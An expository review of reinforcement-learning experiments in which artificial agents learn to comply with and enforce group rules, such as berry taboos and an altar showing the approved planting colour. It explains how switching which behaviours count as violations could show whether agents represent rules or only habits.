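# Rule-switching experiments that change which behaviours count as violations

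## What a rule switch is and what it is meant to show

In a rule switch, an experimenter changes which behaviours are punishable among a group of artificial agents and keeps everything else in the agents' world the same. Agents that reliably obey a rule may have learned something that represents the rule, or a few separate habits that happen to fit it. The two look alike as long as the rule stays the same, so the experimenter changes the rule to tell them apart.

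For example, the members of a simulated foraging group may learn, over a long period of training, to avoid red berries and to punish any member that eats one. The experimenter then abruptly changes the rule so that red berries are allowed and green ones, which everybody has been eating, are punishable. The berries still grow in the same places and have the same food value as before. Each agent now has to stop eating green berries, and it also has to stop punishing agents that eat red berries and start punishing those that eat green ones.

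A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for what it did. The violation category is the set of behaviours punishable at a given time. Redirection is the shift of compliance, or of punishment, from the old violation category to the new one. The experimenter records how long each kind of redirection takes.

The answer matters in practice because a robot that cannot drop an outdated norm quickly may help keep that norm in use. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn good conduct from approved texts such as children's stories, and points out that stories from twenty or even ten years ago may contain parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

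### Learning from reward

The agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning, a formal version of trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is its mapping from observations to actions. In current systems a neural network computes the policy. It takes in the observation, often a small window of coloured pixels, and outputs a probability for each possible action. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine this computation. The network also predicts how much reward lies ahead, and when the outcome is better or worse than predicted, the learning algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂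 + …, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Experimenters do not program rules into these agents. In the berry experiment that most of this literature builds on, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*) started every agent with random weights and only the most basic actions, such as turning or stepping forward. The agents had no prior representation of a norm, a violation or a punishment.

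A Markov game is the standard formal description of several learners sharing one world. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everybody's actions, and a separate reward for each agent. *Altared Environments*, a study of agents that can consult a visible display of the group's rule, uses the name "Markov game with sanctions" for a game in which one of the available actions is a beam that reduces its target's reward. Once agents have such an action, each of them is part of the others' environment. When neighbours begin to punish the eating of red berries, eating one is no longer worthwhile, although the berry itself has not changed. The effect can be large. In the experiment of Köster and colleagues, a berry was worth 4 points and a hit from the beam took away 35, so one sanction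 cancelled the gain from almost nine berries.

A sanction also arrives soon after the act, which makes it easier for a reinforcement learner to work out which of its many past actions caused the loss. This problem, known as credit assignment, gets harder with delay because more unrelated actions come in between. Köster and colleagues made one berry poisonous, with an effect that set in 100 steps after eating. Agents learned to avoid the berry in groups that punished eating it, but never did in a world without taboos.

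The agent that fires the beam need not have been harmed. If one forager snatches another's food and the victim hits back, that is second-party retaliation, which requires only that the victim feel wronged. In third-party punishment, a bystander punishes the offender because the group classes the act as a violation. Punishment among people is often mild. An essay by Hadfield and co-authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists mockery, criticism, refusal to cooperate and ostracism as forms of punishment, alongside physical injury and material loss.

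### Hadfield and Weingast's account of normative order

The theory behind most of these experiments comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who set it out in 2012 and developed it in 2014. They divide a normative order into two parts. The first is a binary classification, which labels every behaviour as either punishable or not. The second is enforcement, and they concentrate on the decentralised kind, in which ordinary members of the group punish voluntarily. An order exists when the two form an equilibrium in which self-interested agents benefit from punishing the behaviours labelled punishable, and therefore also benefit from avoiding those behaviours themselves.

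Hadfield and Weingast try to explain why anyone takes on the burden of punishing and how volunteers come to punish the same behaviours, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. If a group solves both problems, compliance follows. Why people punish is still an open question, as the Knight essay acknowledges. They may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, they may be punished themselves if they don't, or they may punish to signal continued support for an order that would otherwise collapse.

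Their answer to the second problem is a classification institution, a shared source that says which behaviours are punishable. It can be a court, a council of elders or a posted sign. It can also be entirely implicit, so that a newcomer can learn the classification only by watching what people do and what they punish, or by asking them. Köster and colleagues use the example of medieval Iceland, where an official "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful, but there were no public enforcers and citizens were responsible for shunning outlaws. Whatever its form, the institution has to yield a single classification, because a group in which half the members punish eating red berries and half punish eating green ones is split into two factions and has no order.

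Separating classification from enforcement also allows the rules to change. A legislature can introduce a seat belt requirement, and order continues after a period of adjustment because people still look to the legislature and back its decisions. The Knight essay treats being able to revise the classification without destroying the order as a main advantage of law over custom. A rule switch reproduces this kind of change in a small experiment. The classification is a function C that assigns each action in each state 1 if the action is punishable and 0 if it is not. The experimenter runs the world under C₀ up to some moment and under C₁ from then on. The switch changes only which acts attract sanctions, while the map, the berries, the available actions and what an agent loses by firing the beam stay the same.

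In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier version of the berry study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) noted that they did not have to assume that agents can understand what a rule is. They define compliance only as avoiding the behaviours that the group's scheme classifies as punishable. This definition is useful for studying how order arises, but less useful for studying what the agents have learned, because agents that work very differently internally can behave in the same way.

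### Normative competence

Members of a changing order need an ability that Hadfield and colleagues (2026) have since called normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports their definition as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that produced them, and then adjust both compliance and sanctioning. The Knight essay uses nearly the same wording but mentions only adjusting "future actions". The *NormGym* version suits a rule switch better because it includes changing which behaviour one punishes.

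For the foragers, the definition involves several steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. An agent that eats a green berry and loses reward has to recognise that a neighbour caused the loss, not a bad berry. It has to link the sanction to the berry's colour, although the place, the time or the agents nearby could equally explain it. Then it has to stop eating green berries and also punish others who eat them.

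Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, insists that this competence is different from learning the norms. Her example is a person placed in an unfamiliar human community, anywhere and at any time, who has no list of its rules and works them out by watching. Any such list goes out of date, and the competence is whatever allows the person to make a new one.

The Knight essay also offers a formal version. Suppose an agent faces a normative environment, meaning a classification together with the way the group sanctions violations, drawn from a distribution of possible environments. The agent is ε-competent for that distribution if its policy earns within ε of what an agent that knew the environment from the start would earn. The essay adds that ε cannot always shrink to zero, because if the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be punished, every learner's earnings fall short by at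 least the amount of that punishment. The same limit applies to a rule switch. With no sign to consult and no other offender to watch, even an ideal forager would eat one green berry after the change, so a single early mistake is not evidence against an agent.

Competence in this sense does not imply good faith. The essay distinguishes such competence from principled adherence to the community's rules, which holds even where a violation would probably go unpunished. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly distinguishes following a norm for instrumental reasons from endorsing it, which requires finding compliance rewarding in itself. Reinforcement learners that avoid a berry because eating it loses them points comply for instrumental reasons by design. A rule switch can show how such an agent tracks a rule, which is a separate matter from whether the agent would follow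 the rule unobserved.

### A regularity is not yet a norm

Everyone in a village may avoid red berries because they taste foul. This is a behavioural regularity, a pattern in what people do, and nobody would punish someone who ate the berries. Norms usually show up as regularities too, but social sanctions and pressure keep these in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). A person who adopts a norm uses it to guide their own conduct and to judge their own and other people's.

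It is easy to confuse what a community does with what it requires, and current AI systems do. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a community that enforced one arbitrary rule about how to write messages. Its members also had a few quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, even when copying carried an explicit penalty.

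Steady compliance under one fixed rule cannot show whether an agent has learned to avoid red berries or to avoid whatever the group punishes, because the red berries are exactly the punishable ones throughout training. An agent with a plain aversion to red, an agent that copies its neighbours' diet and an agent that keeps track of what the group currently punishes will all avoid the same berries, and a longer run under the same rule will not distinguish them.

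Whom an agent punishes does not always show whether it is enforcing a rule or reacting to unfamiliar behaviour. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement may be very simple: familiar behaviour feels good to observe, unfamiliar behaviour feels bad, and people are less friendly to whoever makes them feel bad. Among foragers who have long avoided red berries, eating one is both forbidden and unusual, so an agent that punishes forbidden behaviour and one that punishes unusual behaviour would punish the same foragers. If the rule then switches to forbid green berries and allow red ones, the two agents would at first punish different foragers, because eating green is still familiar and eating red is still unusual.

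### The inference and its rival

A rule switch is meant to test whether an agent has a represented rule or only separate habits. A represented rule is an internal state that stands for the violation category as a whole and guides both the agent's compliance and its punishment of others. If an agent has one, evidence that the category has changed should alter both behaviours. For example, a forager that is sanctioned for eating a green berry should avoid green berries and also begin to punish those who eat them, without having to learn each response separately. Compliance and punishment that change quickly and together would therefore be a sign of a represented rule. In an agent with only separate habits, they should change more slowly and at different rates.

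The rival reading accepts the fast redirection but denies the conclusion, holding that the switch measures how fast a well-practised learner picks up a new habit. After long training, an agent can already see colours, steer towards food, aim the beam and recover from a loss. It has little left to learn when green replaces red, and it receives a large penalty soon after each mistake. An ordinary habit might well change quickly under those conditions, and the punishing habit might change for a separate reason, since the switch also changes which punishments are rewarded. The change is also quick only relative to the whole training run, the first fifth of which took 200 million time steps for Köster and colleagues.

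Both readings predict that agents will eventually adjust, so eventual adjustment favours neither. The human case cannot be used to interpret the artificial one, because researchers also disagree about whether and how individual people represent norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that the mind stores norms as sentence-like rules, others that reinforcement-learning systems in the brain hold them implicitly as maps of where reward lies, and others that some norms are not represented in any individual and emerge from repeated interaction.

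There is more theory about rule switches than direct evidence. Köster and colleagues fixed the norms in advance and kept each population under one set of taboos throughout; their 2020 version includes letting norms change among its next steps. *Altared Environments* also used an institution with fixed information and leaves rules that change across or within episodes to future research. It predicts that agents which have learned to consult the display will adapt quickly in new environments, but it reports no test of this. In the environment of Li and colleagues, a newcomer has to discover one of 50 hidden norms, but the norm stays the same throughout each episode. The newcomer learns a rule without having to give up an old one, which is a different and probably easier task. None of these experiments shows how agents behave after a rule switch, so any claim about that is still a prediction.

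## How experimenters define a violation and then change it

In these experiments, the rule exists only in the simulator, as a few conditions that decide which acts change an agent's appearance and which beam shots earn a reward. The conditions the experimenter edits determine what the agents can detect after a switch. Two published environments, one built around eating berries and one around planting them, show how the conditions work.

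### The berry world

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), the manuscript of their 2022 paper, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a flat grid where 24 types of berry grow, each a different colour. A population has 12 agents, and 8 of them play in each episode, a single run of the game from a fresh start. An agent can move in four directions, turn left or right, or fire the beam at an agent next to it. Eating a berry gives an agent 4 points, and berries grow back so fast that agents don't have to compete for them. The pink berry also gives 4 points but is poisonous. Once the poison sets in, each berry the poisoned agent eats gives it only 1 point.

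The experimenter chooses which berry types are taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the simulator marks the agent so that other agents see it in a different colour. Whenever one agent hits another with the beam, the target loses 35 points and the punisher loses 20. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark.

An agent's mark is visible to its neighbours straight away but hidden from the agent itself. Köster and colleagues hid it because an agent that saw itself change colour right after eating a berry could easily work out which berry was forbidden. The agent therefore learns of its violation only when another agent hits it.

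The experiment had three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless green one. Each taboo condition had 15 populations. Since no population changed condition, the comparison shows only how a rule affects a group that has it from the start.

### The altar world

*Altared Environments* adapts Allelopathic Harvest, a planting game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test worlds. In the original game, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an unripe berry ripens at each step with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of berries of the same colour on the map. Suppose the map holds 300 berries. If the three colours are equally common, b is 100 and a berry takes 2,000 steps on average to ripen, the length of an episode. If all 300 berries are the same colour, the average falls to about 667 steps. A group therefore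 does best by planting a single colour everywhere.

The altar version keeps this incentive. Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. An agent gets 1 point for eating a ripe berry, or 2 if the berry is its favourite colour. Eight of the agents prefer red and eight prefer green, so the two halves of the group benefit when different colours dominate. Planting earns no points, so each agent is better off leaving it to the others.

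The rule in this world is to plant the approved colour, so an agent violates it by planting any other colour or by not planting at all. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted. After eating, it turns grey with some probability and stays grey until it plants again. Its appearance shows what it has done, but an onlooker must know the rule to tell whether that was a violation. In the berry world, the mark itself shows that an agent is punishable, so the onlooker does not need to know the rule.

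When a punisher fires at another agent, both lose 10 points, and the punisher gains 20 if the target is a violator. The punisher's net payoff is +10 when the target's colour, c, differs from the approved colour, A, and −10 when they match.

The altar is a three-by-three patch of tiles in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. Each agent has a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps on an altar tile, the simulator copies the altar's content into the slot, and the agent's observations include that content from then on. The agents depend on this slot because their networks consist only of fully connected layers and carry nothing over from one step to the next. The agents of Köster and colleagues have a recurrent network, which can retain information over many steps.

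The payoffs from a single hit, in points, are as follows.

| | Berry world | Altar world |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher, when the target is a violator | +15 | +10 |
| Punisher, when the target is not | −20 | −10 |
| Target | −35 | −10 |
| Whole group, when the target is a violator | −20 | 0 |
| Whole group, when the target is not | −55 | −20 |
| Chance of a violation above which firing pays | 4/7 | 1/2 |

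The last row follows from the first two. In the berry world, firing at a target that is a violator with probability p earns 15p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 20/35. An agent that has become unsure of the rule and has no mark to go by should therefore hold its fire slightly more often in the berry world than in the altar world.

### What the altar comparison found

*Altared Environments* compares three conditions. In the free sanctioning condition, there is no rule, and firing does not change the punisher's reward. In the hidden-rule condition, red is the approved colour and the payoffs in the table apply, but the map does not display the rule. The altar condition keeps those payoffs and adds a red altar and the memory slots.

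The groups with an altar earned the most throughout training, counting only what agents gained from berries and lost by being hit. The hidden-rule groups came second. Under free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. With either version of the rule, more than 95% of the berries were red halfway through an episode, so the altar made little difference to the final state of the map. It made more difference to the agents' conduct, because several agents in the hidden-rule groups still planted other colours or did not plant.

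Wrongful punishment declined in both versions. Correct punishment increased over training in the altar groups, while the hidden-rule agents mostly stopped punishing. Once nearly all the berries are red, the main remaining offence is to stop planting and live off the others' work, and only the altar groups kept punishing it.

The experiment used only a red altar, with no green one for comparison, and the training details do not give the number of repeated runs. *Altared Environments* conjectures that the altar helped because agents learned to connect what it displayed with what they earned for punishing. But the altar was always red, and an agent earned the same for hitting a green planter whether its slot was empty or held red, so nothing in the slot could have helped it decide whom to hit. The altar may have helped as a landmark that brought agents together, or simply as an additional input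 to the network, but the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a fixed altar cannot prepare agents for a switch

The same problem would undermine a rule switch added to this experiment. Suppose an experimenter trains a group with a red altar, changes it to green and finds that the agents carry on as before. This wouldn't show that they are unable to follow a displayed rule. During training, an agent that ignores the altar and always treats red as approved gets exactly as much reward as one that reads the altar, so training doesn't favour reading it.

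The network may not have learned how to process a green altar. If the slot encodes each colour as a separate input, the input for green is zero throughout training. The learning algorithm changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on this input keep their random initial values. The agent's first response to a green altar would then be partly random.

The remedy is to vary the altar's colour, and the payoffs with it, from one training episode to the next. An agent then earns more by reading the altar, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. Suppose that all three colours are equally likely to be approved and that a potential target is equally likely to have planted any of them. An agent that ignores the altar and hits everyone it meets is right two times out of three and earns an average of 3.3 points per encounter. An agent that reads the altar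 and hits only violators earns 6.7. A two-colour design gives agents a clearer reason to read the altar, because hitting everyone then earns nothing on average, while hitting only violators earns 5.

In a group that mostly complies, most agents wear the approved colour, so an agent can learn to punish whoever looks different from the majority without ever visiting the altar. It would seem to follow the altar's display until most agents were no longer wearing the approved colour. This happens immediately after a mid-episode switch, and an experimenter can also arrange it by surrounding the agent with scripted neighbours whose colours are evenly mixed.

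### Hidden, marked and displayed switches

In a hidden switch, the experimenter changes only the payoffs, so nothing on the map looks different. Suppose a group in the planting game without an altar has been trained to plant red, and green then becomes the approved colour. Almost every agent is red, and the agents have learned not to fire at red neighbours because doing so used to cost them 10 points. Hitting a red neighbour would now earn them 10, but an agent can discover this only by trying it. An agent could also detect the rule change by hitting a green agent and losing points, but a compliant group contains few green agents. It would learn nothing from hitting a blue or grey agent, since both colours are punishable under either rule.

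An agent that only plants berries has to wait even longer to learn of the switch. Its first evidence is a hit it receives for being red, and nobody has a reason to deliver one until some punisher has discovered that such hits are now rewarded. A hidden switch therefore means that the earliest possible change in compliance comes later than the earliest possible change in punishment, however capable the agents are.

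In a marked switch, the experimenter changes which acts lead to a mark. In the berry world, the simulator might stop marking agents that eat one harmless berry and start marking those that eat another. An agent that sees a neighbour eat the newly banned berry and change colour has evidence of the new rule before any agent has fired a shot. An agent that only comes across the neighbour later can tell that the neighbour is punishable, but not why. The eater cannot see its own mark, so it has no direct evidence of the new rule until it is hit and loses 35 points.

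The mark looks the same before and after the switch, so an agent that has learned to fire at marked neighbours can punish the new violators without changing its policy. Switching the rule in an experiment with marks is therefore a good test of whether agents change how they comply, but a poor test of whether they change what they punish. To test both, the experimenter needs each agent's appearance to show what it did and let other agents judge whether that was a violation, as the planters' colours do.

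With either design, it is harder for agents to notice that the old ban has ended than that the new one has begun. An agent that never eats red berries gets no signal when eating them stops being an offence. To find out, it would have to eat one or see a neighbour eat one without being marked.

In a displayed switch, the altar and the payoffs change together. An agent can learn of the change as soon as it steps on the altar, before it has punished anyone or been hit. It can use that one reading to decide both what to plant and whom to punish, if it learned in training to use the altar for both. The displayed switch is therefore the most direct of the three for testing whether one piece of information changes both behaviours. The altar's colour is also visible on the map, so an agent might notice the change from nearby before stepping on it. An experimenter who wants to know exactly when each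 agent learned of the switch could show the colour only to agents standing on the altar.

A display can also reach every agent at once. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed an agent driven by a language model in a farming community where chieftains announce which of five crops to harvest at the start of every time step. If a chieftain changed from apples to plums, every agent would hear at the next step. The announcements stayed on apples in the reported runs, so these include no switch. In one experiment, the community ignored the chieftain, harvested a different fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five such neighbours, an agent equipped to work out which authority the group follows almost stopped picking apples. Changing the display without changing what the group punishes is therefore not a rule switch, and an agent that ignores the new display in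 that case is behaving sensibly.

### Out-of-date information after a mid-episode switch

When the altar changes colour during an episode, the agent's memory slot keeps the old colour until the agent next steps on the altar. An agent that read "red" at step 100 and has not been back will still have red in its slot at step 1,500, even if the altar turned green at step 1,000. It will go on planting red and sparing red neighbours. In a plot of behaviour against time, it will look like a slow learner or one that persists out of habit, although it is correctly following the last information it received.

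Suppose one agent returns to the altar 50 steps after the switch and another after 700, and each corrects its behaviour 30 steps later. Their delays are 80 and 730 steps if counted from the switch, but both are 30 if counted from when each agent read the new rule. The experimenter should therefore log every visit to the altar and report the time taken to reach it separately from the time taken to correct the behaviour. Alternatively, the simulator can write the new colour into every slot at the switch, so that agents don't have to search for the new rule and the delay measures only their response to it.

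Training affects how often agents return to the altar. If the altar changes only between episodes, one visit per episode provides all the available information, and a second visit takes time away from eating. Agents trained this way have no reason to return, and many would probably never notice a switch in the middle of an episode. An experimenter who wants to know whether agents keep checking the rule must also change the altar during some of the training episodes.

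The agents' appearances can also be out of date. In the altar world, an agent that planted red while red was approved is still red after the switch, so it can be punished for planting that was allowed at the time, and a neighbour who hits it earns 10 points. In the berry world, a mark lasts until someone punishes the agent, so an agent marked under the old rule can still be marked under the new one. Clearing the marks at the switch solves the problem in the berry world, but resetting everyone to grey would not solve it in the altar world, because grey agents are punishable too. There the experimenter could suspend payoffs for punishment until each agent has had time to plant again, or count only punishment for acts committed after the switch.

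A mid-episode switch in the altar world also leaves a map full of red berries. The agents have to replant it, and the mixture of colours slows ripening until they finish. Total reward would therefore fall for a while even if every agent adopted the new rule immediately, so it is a poor measure of redirection here.

### When to make the switch

If the rule switches during training, the agents' weights can adapt to the new payoffs. The experiment then measures relearning, which will probably succeed given enough time. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) describes the need to retrain after every change in the norms as a drawback of an existing method for keeping reinforcement learners to social, legal and ethical norms. All the agents also learn at the same time, so one of them may be slow to comply only because its neighbours are slow to punish. Sarkar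 and colleagues avoided this kind of interdependence by scripting the behaviour of the other community members. In a rule switch, scripted neighbours could adopt the new rule immediately, leaving only one agent's adjustment to explain.

Switching the rule between episodes removes most traces of the old one. Each episode starts with new berries, and the experimenter can also clear slots and marks, which leaves only what the weights have stored. Li and colleagues similarly vary the rule from one community to the next, and their 50 norms cover more than choices between two colours. Twelve norms restrict where an agent may go, 11 restrict how or when it may act, 16 govern how it must behave in relation to others, and 11 concern allocation. A switch could stay within one of these groups, for example by closing one location and opening another, or it could replace a rule about places with one about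 the order of actions. The second kind of switch would presumably be harder, because the agent would have to watch for a different type of event, not just a different location.

A frozen-weight test, in which the agents act but the learning algorithm no longer updates their weights, rules out relearning. Any redirection must then come from what an agent observes and, if its network has a memory, from what it has retained. The existing agents are poorly suited to some versions of this test. The agents of Köster and colleagues receive only the pixels in their field of view as input. Their rewards go to the learning algorithm, not the network, so with frozen weights a loss of 35 points would not affect what an agent did next unless it also saw something of the attack. In the altar world, a frozen agent has no memory apart from its slot, so it could respond to a hidden switch only by reacting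 to the colours in view. To test frozen agents on a hidden switch, an experimenter therefore has to feed each agent's latest reward back into its network and give that network a memory.

Even while training continues, the weights stay fixed for short periods. The altar agents' learning algorithm collects a batch of 32,000 observations before it updates the weights. If each agent's observations count separately, that is 2,000 steps of play for a group of 16, as much as one full episode. Rewards cannot change an agent's policy between updates, so any redirection during that time must come from the inputs. An experimenter who records when the updates occur can therefore distinguish a response to the display from relearning without freezing the weights.

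### Why both berries should be harmless

The obvious switch in the berry world would be to lift the ban on the poisonous berry and ban a harmless one, but the results would be hard to interpret. If agents keep avoiding the poisonous berry after the ban ends, they might be perseverating, meaning that they continue to avoid or punish what the old rule banned. They might equally be acting sensibly, since eating the poisonous berry still reduces the value of every berry eaten later from 4 points to 1. If they start eating it, they have adjusted to the new rule but are worse off.

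A switch in the opposite direction, from a harmless berry to the poisonous one, is no better, because the agents then have two reasons to avoid the newly banned berry and the experimenter cannot tell how much of the change is due to punishment. Poison also alters the incentive to punish. Hitting a marked neighbour is worth as much as 15 berries to a poisoned agent, but less than 4 to a healthy one. A change in how many agents are poisoned could therefore change the amount of punishment independently of the rule.

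Two harmless berries with the same food value and abundance avoid these problems, because only the rule distinguishes them. The experimenter can ban berry A first in half of the populations and berry B first in the other half, in case one colour is easier to see than the other. With 24 types available, the experimenter can also add a third harmless berry that is never banned, as a control. Köster and colleagues point out that agents may avoid poison imprecisely, for instance by moving more slowly in general. An agent that eats less of everything will also eat less of the banned berry, so the experimenter needs the control berry to tell whether the agent has learned to avoid the banned one in particular.

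In the condition with two taboos, the experimenter can keep the poisonous berry banned throughout and change only which harmless berry is taboo. Punishment of agents that eat the poisonous berry should then stay roughly constant. If this punishment collapses, the switch has disrupted enforcement as a whole.

Colours in the altar world are less neutral than harmless berries, because eight agents prefer green and the other eight prefer red. When the approved colour changes from red to green, the first group gains and the second loses. Fast compliance among the green-preferring agents may therefore reflect their taste as much as the rule. The experimenter could make all berries equally valuable to everyone, or report the two groups separately and run the switch in both directions.

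### An experiment in which the rule does change

No published follow-up to *Altared Environments* appears to have varied the altar's content. The nearest experiment uses fines instead of punishment by other agents. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman had five learning agents draw on a shared resource while a sixth, the regulator, repeatedly changed how much each of the five was allowed to take.

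The players take turns, and each can consume up to 1,500 units per turn. After every round of five turns, the resource grows by 0.3R(1 − R/50,000), where R is the amount left. Growth peaks when R is 25,000, at 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player. The players can therefore ruin the resource if they take as much as they like. A player that exceeds the current limit receives a fine based on how much it took, the limit and a multiplier. The starting limit is drawn at random around 375 units, and at each update the regulator can move the limit by up to 400 units and the multiplier by up to 0.5. The regulator's reward is the sum of what the players earn.

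Players always see the current limit, the current multiplier and the amount of resource left, so their information is never out of date. The limit varies during training and the fines vary with it, so players have a reason to take the limit into account. This design therefore avoids both of the altar's problems.

The experiment compared updates to the limit every 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps, with ten runs per setting and episodes of at most 1,000 steps. At the shortest interval, each player has only ten turns before the regulator can change the limit. These groups still reached the highest average consumption, about 600,000 units per episode, but this fell by a third around episode 4,000. Cheang and colleagues suspect the drop came from a training instability common in reinforcement learning. Groups with updates every 200 steps did not settle at the level of groups with more frequent updates,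 and groups with updates every 500 steps never reached it. In a second experiment, fixed fine multipliers of 2 and 3 led to higher consumption than multipliers of 0.5 and 1.

If the players had needed many turns to adjust to each new limit, frequent changes should have hurt them, but for most of training they did not. This is only weak evidence of quick adjustment, because frequent updates also gave the regulator more practice and more chances to prevent a collapse, which is how Cheang and colleagues explain the result. A well-trained regulator may also have changed the limit only slightly each time. The experiment cannot show whether players redirect their punishment after a rule switch, which is half of what a switch is meant to measure, because the environment imposes the fines. Each player's consumption in the first few turns after a new limit would show how quickly they complied, but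 the reported results are totals for whole episodes.

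## Why punishment and compliance redirect at different speeds

Punishing an offender takes much the same skills whatever the rule is. A forager has to notice the offender, chase it, face it and fire the beam, and none of these steps depends on which berry the offender ate. But to comply, a forager has to recognise each banned berry for itself and avoid eating it. Köster and colleagues explain the berry experiment by arguing that skill at enforcement carries over from one norm to the next, while agents have to learn compliance afresh for each norm.

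If they are right, punishment should redirect faster than compliance after a rule switch. Their experiment did not test this prediction, because its taboos never changed.

### Enforcement comes first

At the start of training, the agents act at random, and some of their shots hit neighbours that have broken no rule. Both agents lose points from such a hit, and every population first learns to stop making them. Populations without taboos stop soonest, because no shot earns points there. In populations with taboos, the number of hits on marked agents then rises steeply before it falls.

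Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill at enforcement. The fall could mean that agents were breaking the taboo less often or that punishers were losing interest. The time agents spend marked declines steadily, but this doesn't settle the question because a hit removes the mark, so quicker punishment would shorten that time even if nobody complied. The number of taboo berries eaten is more informative. It drops along with the hits on marked agents, which suggests that punishers had fewer offenders to punish.

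Agents in this world could hardly have learned to comply before they learned to punish mainly marked agents. An agent learns that a berry is taboo only when neighbours hit the agent, and untrained neighbours do so with little regard to what it has just eaten. Agents can start to learn from these hits which berries are taboo only when punishers aim mainly at marked agents.

Children may learn in the opposite order because, according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, their early enforcement builds on early compliance. That account also suggests that people often punish whatever is unfamiliar. If the agents did the same, they would punish eating green berries only after it had become rare, so punishment would redirect after compliance. The berry experiment is not evidence against this account of children, because its agents earn points for hitting marked neighbours and so have a reason to punish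 that is unrelated to familiarity.

### What a second taboo adds

The main evidence that enforcement is a general skill comes from comparing groups that ban only the poisonous berry with groups that also ban a harmless one. Köster and colleagues call the extra taboo a silly rule. Early in training, the groups with two taboos eat more banned berries and punish more, as expected when twice as many types are banned. Later, they eat fewer banned berries in total than the groups with one taboo and spend less time poisoned.

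To test whether this made the groups better off, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the total reward of populations with one taboo and those with two. The populations with two taboos earned more in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.005, which the fourth and fifth periods meet but the sixth does not. The benefit was therefore temporary, appearing between roughly 300 million and 500 million steps into a run of a billion.

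Köster and colleagues' explanation is that more violations give punishers more practice, so they improve sooner, and their neighbours then have a clearer reason to avoid the poisonous berry. The experimenters assigned the taboos, so the second taboo must have caused the difference, but it may also have worked in another way. Agents in groups with the second taboo are punished more often early on, which gives them more practice at connecting a sudden loss with a berry they ate. That would be a general skill in compliance, which fits poorly with the proposed asymmetry, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of practice at punishing.

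Differences between populations under the same rules support the same conclusion. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), perhaps because nearly all of these populations punished a lot early on, so punishment varied less. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations may be confounded, since all the agents react to one another. A population that learned everything quickly would both punish and avoid poison early.

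A second taboo also seems to make punishment more stable. In their 2020 version, Köster and colleagues found that some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately and then went back to hitting unmarked agents, while none of the populations with two taboos relapsed. They note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. A relapse that happened to follow a rule switch would look like confusion about the new rule, so an experimenter needs comparison populations whose rule never changes.

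### Alone in a room with one object

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues ran a frozen-weight test. They copied every agent's network at 20 points in training and put each copy in a small, empty black room facing a single object. The object was the poisonous berry, the harmless berry that some groups banned, one of four berries that no group banned, or a marked agent. A trial ended when the copy ate the berry or hit the marked agent, or after 30 steps. They repeated each trial 20 times and used the average number of steps to measure how strongly the copy was drawn to the object.

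Only agents from groups with a taboo learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents trained with two taboos also avoided the harmless banned berry, and they avoided the poisonous berry more and were quicker to hit the marked agent than agents trained with one taboo. Populations whose agents readily hit the marked agent in the first fifth of training were slower to approach the poisonous berry in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.86 (p < 0.0001) with one taboo and −0.46 (p = 0.085) with two. Testing agents alone removes their neighbours' influence during the test but not during training, so that influence could still confound these correlations.

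The most useful detail for a rule switch is that trained agents hit the marked agent even though it had not eaten anything in front of them and no berry was in sight. They evidently do not need to witness the offence. The test did not include an unmarked agent, so we cannot tell from this test alone whether the mark provoked the shot. In the full game, though, trained agents rarely hit unmarked neighbours.

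In the berry trials, agents complied with the ban even though no punisher was present. They had learned to avoid the banned berry itself, so they would presumably keep avoiding it after their neighbours stopped punishing people for eating it.

Much of the asymmetry, however, comes from the environment's design. Both taboos produce the same mark, so a punisher that has learned to respond to one violation already responds to the other. The eater cannot see its own mark, and the two banned berries share no visible feature, so learning to avoid one helps little with avoiding the other. Agents would have to learn more about enforcement for each new rule if each taboo had its own mark, and they could learn to comply with all the taboos at once if every banned berry were striped. The asymmetry is therefore clearest where the environment already identifies violations for the punisher.

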